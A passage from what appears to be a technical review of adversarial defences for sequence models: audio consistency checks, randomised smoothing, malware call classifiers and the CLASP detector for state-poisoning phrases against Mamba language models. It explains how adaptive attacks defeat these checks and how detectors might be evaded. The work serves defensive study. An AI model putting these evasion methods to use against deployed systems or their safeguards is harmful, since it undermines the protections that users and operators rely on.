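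*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including this one, and defeated them all. The researchers thought the combined loss in Yang and colleagues' attack was almost right, but the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change, a sign that it was weak. They suspected a fault in how it had been implemented or tuned, but couldn't check because its code was not public.

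Their own version used the same two losses and took the target for the first part of the clip from the start of the full target. For example, if the full target is "open the front door" and the first half of the clip currently produces eight characters, the attack pushes that half towards the first eight, "open the". Pushing it towards whatever the full clip currently produces would make the two losses conflict, because that text is still wrong during most of the search.

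The researchers prepared each clip to pass when cut at 25%, 50% or 75%, and found that it also passed at cuts in between. The attack reduced the perturbation only after the two transcripts matched exactly, so the difference between them is zero. An ordinary clip has a nonzero difference when the cut splits a word, so any threshold that catches the altered clip also flags ordinary ones.

### A consistency check as a term in the loss

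The same approach works against many other checks. Let $T$ be a change that the defender makes to the input, such as cutting, smoothing or adding noise, and suppose the defender flags inputs for which $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$ disagree. An attacker can minimise

$$\|\delta\| + \lambda_1 L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda_2 L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,t'\big),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are outputs that the check would accept as consistent. If $T$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of the second loss as easily as that of the first. For a cut, the calculation is trivial: samples before the cut receive gradients from both losses, and samples after it only from the first.

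An attacker doesn't need the derivative of the edit distance between two transcripts to attack Yang and colleagues' test. The distance is zero whenever both transcripts match their targets, and the attacker can reach each target using the CTC loss, as Carlini and Wagner did. Yang and colleagues thought the test would be hard to attack because it is not differentiable, which is true of the edit distance because it changes in jumps.

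Choosing $T$ at random makes more work for the attacker but doesn't change the principle. An attacker who prepares for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% must process 2.5 times as much audio at each step. The extra condition could also require a louder perturbation, which would help the defender somewhat even if the attack always succeeded.

Later attacks suggest that the gain is small. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, attacked an LSTM recogniser while controlling how consistent the altered audio was over time. They report that this made the examples much harder to detect, with negligible perturbations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, also report examples that resist defences of this kind, though they attacked a convolutional recogniser.

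Other defences do force attackers to use louder perturbations. Yang and colleagues also tested simple changes to the audio, such as rounding each sample to a multiple of 256. Adaptive attacks succeeded against rounding on 98% of LibriSpeech recordings, but the perturbation's peak rose from about 1.6% of the recording's peak to 28%.

### Random noise and voting word by word

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input. The noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation, so the perturbation hardly matters. A classifier defended this way labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. Olivier and Raj (2021) found in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that this vote fails for sentences, because a hundred noisy copies of a recording typically gave a hundred different transcripts.

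They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a 1997 program for combining the outputs of different recognisers. ROVER uses the time at which each word occurs to help line up the transcripts, then chooses the most frequent word at each position. If three copies give "turn the lied off", "turn a light off" and "burn the light off", the vote gives "turn the light off", although no single copy produced it. Without the alignment, a word missing from one transcript would shift all its later words by one position.

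The recogniser also has to cope with the noise. Olivier and Raj either trained it for one more pass through the data with noise added, or left it unchanged and cleaned the noisy audio with a standard filter. They used 16 copies per recording, since the voting time grows faster than the number of copies. The table shows the word error rate in percent on ordinary speech, for two strengths of noise:

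| Recogniser | No defence | Weaker noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, retrained | 9.7 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSpeech 2, filter only | 9.7 | 14 | 26 |
| Transformer, filter only | 5.7 | 8.1 | 15 |

With retraining and the weaker noise, the defence does not reduce accuracy, though it still requires transcribing every recording 16 times. Without retraining, accuracy drops substantially.

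Olivier and Raj tested the defence with adaptive attacks, which averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies. The next table breaks the retrained DeepSpeech 2 defence into its parts, for the weaker noise. It gives word error rates in percent on 100 recordings under PGD, with the perturbation's level relative to the speech:

| Defence | No attack | 1.8% | 5.6% | 10% | 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
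| None | 8 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training with noise | 12 | 50 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Training, and noise in use | 11 | 30 | 57 | 82 | 100 |
| Training, noise and voting | 9 | 31 | 59 | 81 | 100 |

The defence improves performance under attack, but almost entirely because of the noise and the training. Voting, the only part of the defence that uses the order of the words, reduced errors on ordinary speech but made practically no difference under attack.

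Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack still worked against the defended recogniser, but the perturbation had to be much louder, rising from about 4.5% of the speech to 20% with the weaker noise and 40% with the stronger. This makes targeted attacks easy to hear.

Olivier and Raj also make the broader claim that their strongest defence is "robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise", which goes too far. They consider perturbations below roughly 6% to 10% hard to hear. At 5.6%, the untargeted attack, which aims only to ruin the transcript, raised the defended recogniser's error rate from 9% to 59%.

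### What smoothing could certify

Smoothing can in principle come with a proof. If a noisy copy of the recording gives a transcript within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability at least $p > 0.5$, then the same holds with probability above one half for every perturbation whose total size $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

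Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.01$, the weaker noise, and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 0.023. Spread evenly over the 48,000 samples of a three-second clip, this allows a change of about 0.0001 per sample, roughly a hundredth of the noise the defence adds.

Olivier and Raj did not certify any recordings. Estimating $p$ with enough confidence would take tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence, which was impractical with a large recogniser. Certification would also guarantee only that the transcript stays close to the chosen sentence, which could itself be wrong. All the robustness in the tables is therefore empirical, and a better attack could reduce it.

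### Defences for classifiers of program calls

Security software can classify a program as harmful or harmless from the sequence of calls it makes to the operating system. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared defences for LSTMs that read 140 calls at a time. Each call is one of 314 types, and the attacker can add calls but not remove any, because the program has to keep working.

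Their own method, sequence squeezing, merges calls with similar functions until only 157 types remain. The classifier scores both the original and the simplified sequence, and the program raises an alarm if the two confidence scores differ by more than 0.18. This is another consistency check, but the two versions of the input differ in vocabulary rather than length.

Two other defences use order more directly. One trains nine LSTMs on overlapping windows that start at different points in the sequence and averages their scores, so that changes in one place should not affect all of them equally. The other collects "signatures", which are runs of five consecutive calls that occur in known adversarial examples and never in harmless programs. Rosenberg and colleagues also tried adversarial training and replacing each input with its nearest neighbour in the training data or the closest sequence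 from a generative model.

The table shows the percentage of altered harmful programs that the defended classifier still caught. The attacker either had no access to the model's weights, knew the weights, or knew both the weights and the defence. The last two columns give accuracy on unaltered programs and the cost in training and in use:

| Defence | No access | Weights | Weights and defence | Accuracy | Cost |
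|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 48.6 | 87.0 | 38.8 | 90.8 | Low, low |
| Nine ordinary LSTMs | 73.0 | 47.9 | 19.7 | 92.6 | High, high |
| Nine LSTMs, shifted windows | 56.8 | 86.3 | 22.7 | 92.3 | High, high |
| Signatures | 75.4 | 75.4 | 11.7 | 91.8 | High, low |
| Nearest neighbour | 56.1 | 88.8 | 11.7 | 87.9 | None, high |
| Generated sequences | 57.4 | 50.5 | 13.2 | 64.6 | High, high |
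| Adversarial training | 12.4 | 48.3 | 11.2 | 91.8 | High, none |

Without a defence, the accuracy was 91.8%, so most of the methods cost little on ordinary programs. (Elsewhere the same paper gives 98.3% for the undefended LSTM, which makes differences of a percentage point hard to interpret.)

Several defences did better against an attacker with the weights than against one without access. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a sign of a weak attack, so sequence squeezing should get credit for at most 48.6% against an attacker with the weights, not 87%.

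Once the attacker knew the defence, every score fell below 40%. Sequence squeezing held up best, but the attacker stopped after ten rounds, and more rounds might have lowered its score further. Shifted windows seemed far better than nine ordinary LSTMs against an attacker who had only the weights, but the advantage shrank to three percentage points when the attacker knew the defence. Signatures lost most of their value because an attacker can check each added call against them.

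Rosenberg and colleagues argue that a partial defence is still worthwhile because it stops simpler attacks and makes the attacker work harder. That seems reasonable for sequence squeezing, which only doubles the classification time, but training and running nine models is harder to justify when they catch fewer than a quarter of informed attackers.

### Detecting state poisoning

State poisoning attacks use short phrases to make a Mamba model lose what it stored from earlier text. *CLASP* describes a detector for such phrases in documents, intended mainly to protect hybrid language models. The detector first passes each document through a separate Mamba model and looks for unusual patterns there. It can work in front of any language model because it doesn't examine the activations of the model it protects.

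Each of Mamba's 64 blocks produces a vector of 5,120 numbers for every token. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder found 13 components that were strongly active more often on attack phrases than on ordinary text. They took these components from the blocks where the difference was clearest, which gave 45 features per token. Another 364 features summarise the vectors from 26 blocks, using measures such as each vector's mean, maximum and length. A set of decision trees then estimates whether the token belongs to an attack.

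The trees deliberately classify each token without the features of its neighbours, because a detector with access to neighbouring tokens could have memorised the 15 attack phrases used in training. Some ambiguity is therefore unavoidable, since a word like "System" can begin an attack or a line about computer skills.

The researchers used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unaltered, with one or two attack phrases, and with harmless phrases in the same places. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives it in percent for whole documents, using the 200 most informative features:

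| Attack phrases in the test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Also used in training | 99.3 |
| One phrase left out of training | 96.9 |
| First group of five similar phrases left out | 94.3 |
| Second group left out | 98.3 |
| Third group left out | 82.2 |

For individual tokens, the score was 95.9% with familiar phrases and averaged 79.2% when a whole group was new.

The weakest result matters most in practice, because an attacker can write new phrases. With the third group left out, the detector missed 17% of the altered résumés and wrongly flagged about 9% of the unaltered ones. If one résumé in a hundred contained an attack, only about 8% of the flagged résumés would contain one. The researchers recommend human review of flagged documents, which seems necessary at that rate. They also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score in each test, which a defender facing unknown phrases could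 not do in advance.

The detector's evaluation included no adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew which features the detector uses could search for phrases that erase the state but leave the activations looking ordinary. Whether such phrases exist is unknown, so the detector's high scores apply only to attackers who don't try to evade it.

It is also unclear whether the detector picks up damage to the state or the wording of the phrases. Its false alarms included "Answer", "I" and "Write", and the researchers suggest that Mamba may associate writing with overwriting. A Transformer's activations might reveal the same phrases, but the main results don't include that comparison.

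### Which defences depend on order

Using the order of the input is different from using recurrence. A Transformer or convolutional network also processes ordered data, and most of these defences could protect one:

| Defence | Use of order | Recurrent network required |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency test | Compares the start with the whole | No, but later input must affect earlier output |
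| Smoothing with ROVER | Lines up the transcripts for the vote | No |
| Shifted windows | Gives each model a different stretch | No |
| Signatures | Looks for runs of consecutive calls | No |
| Sequence squeezing | None, apart from learning which calls are similar | No |
| Adversarial training | None | No |
| CLASP | Through the state of its own Mamba model | Only in the detector |

The temporal dependency test and the signatures rely entirely on order, and both failed against informed attackers. Smoothing was more robust, but its protection came from noise and training, which would also work on images. None of these defences changes how the protected network updates its hidden state, for example by limiting how far one input can move the state or how much of the state it can erase.
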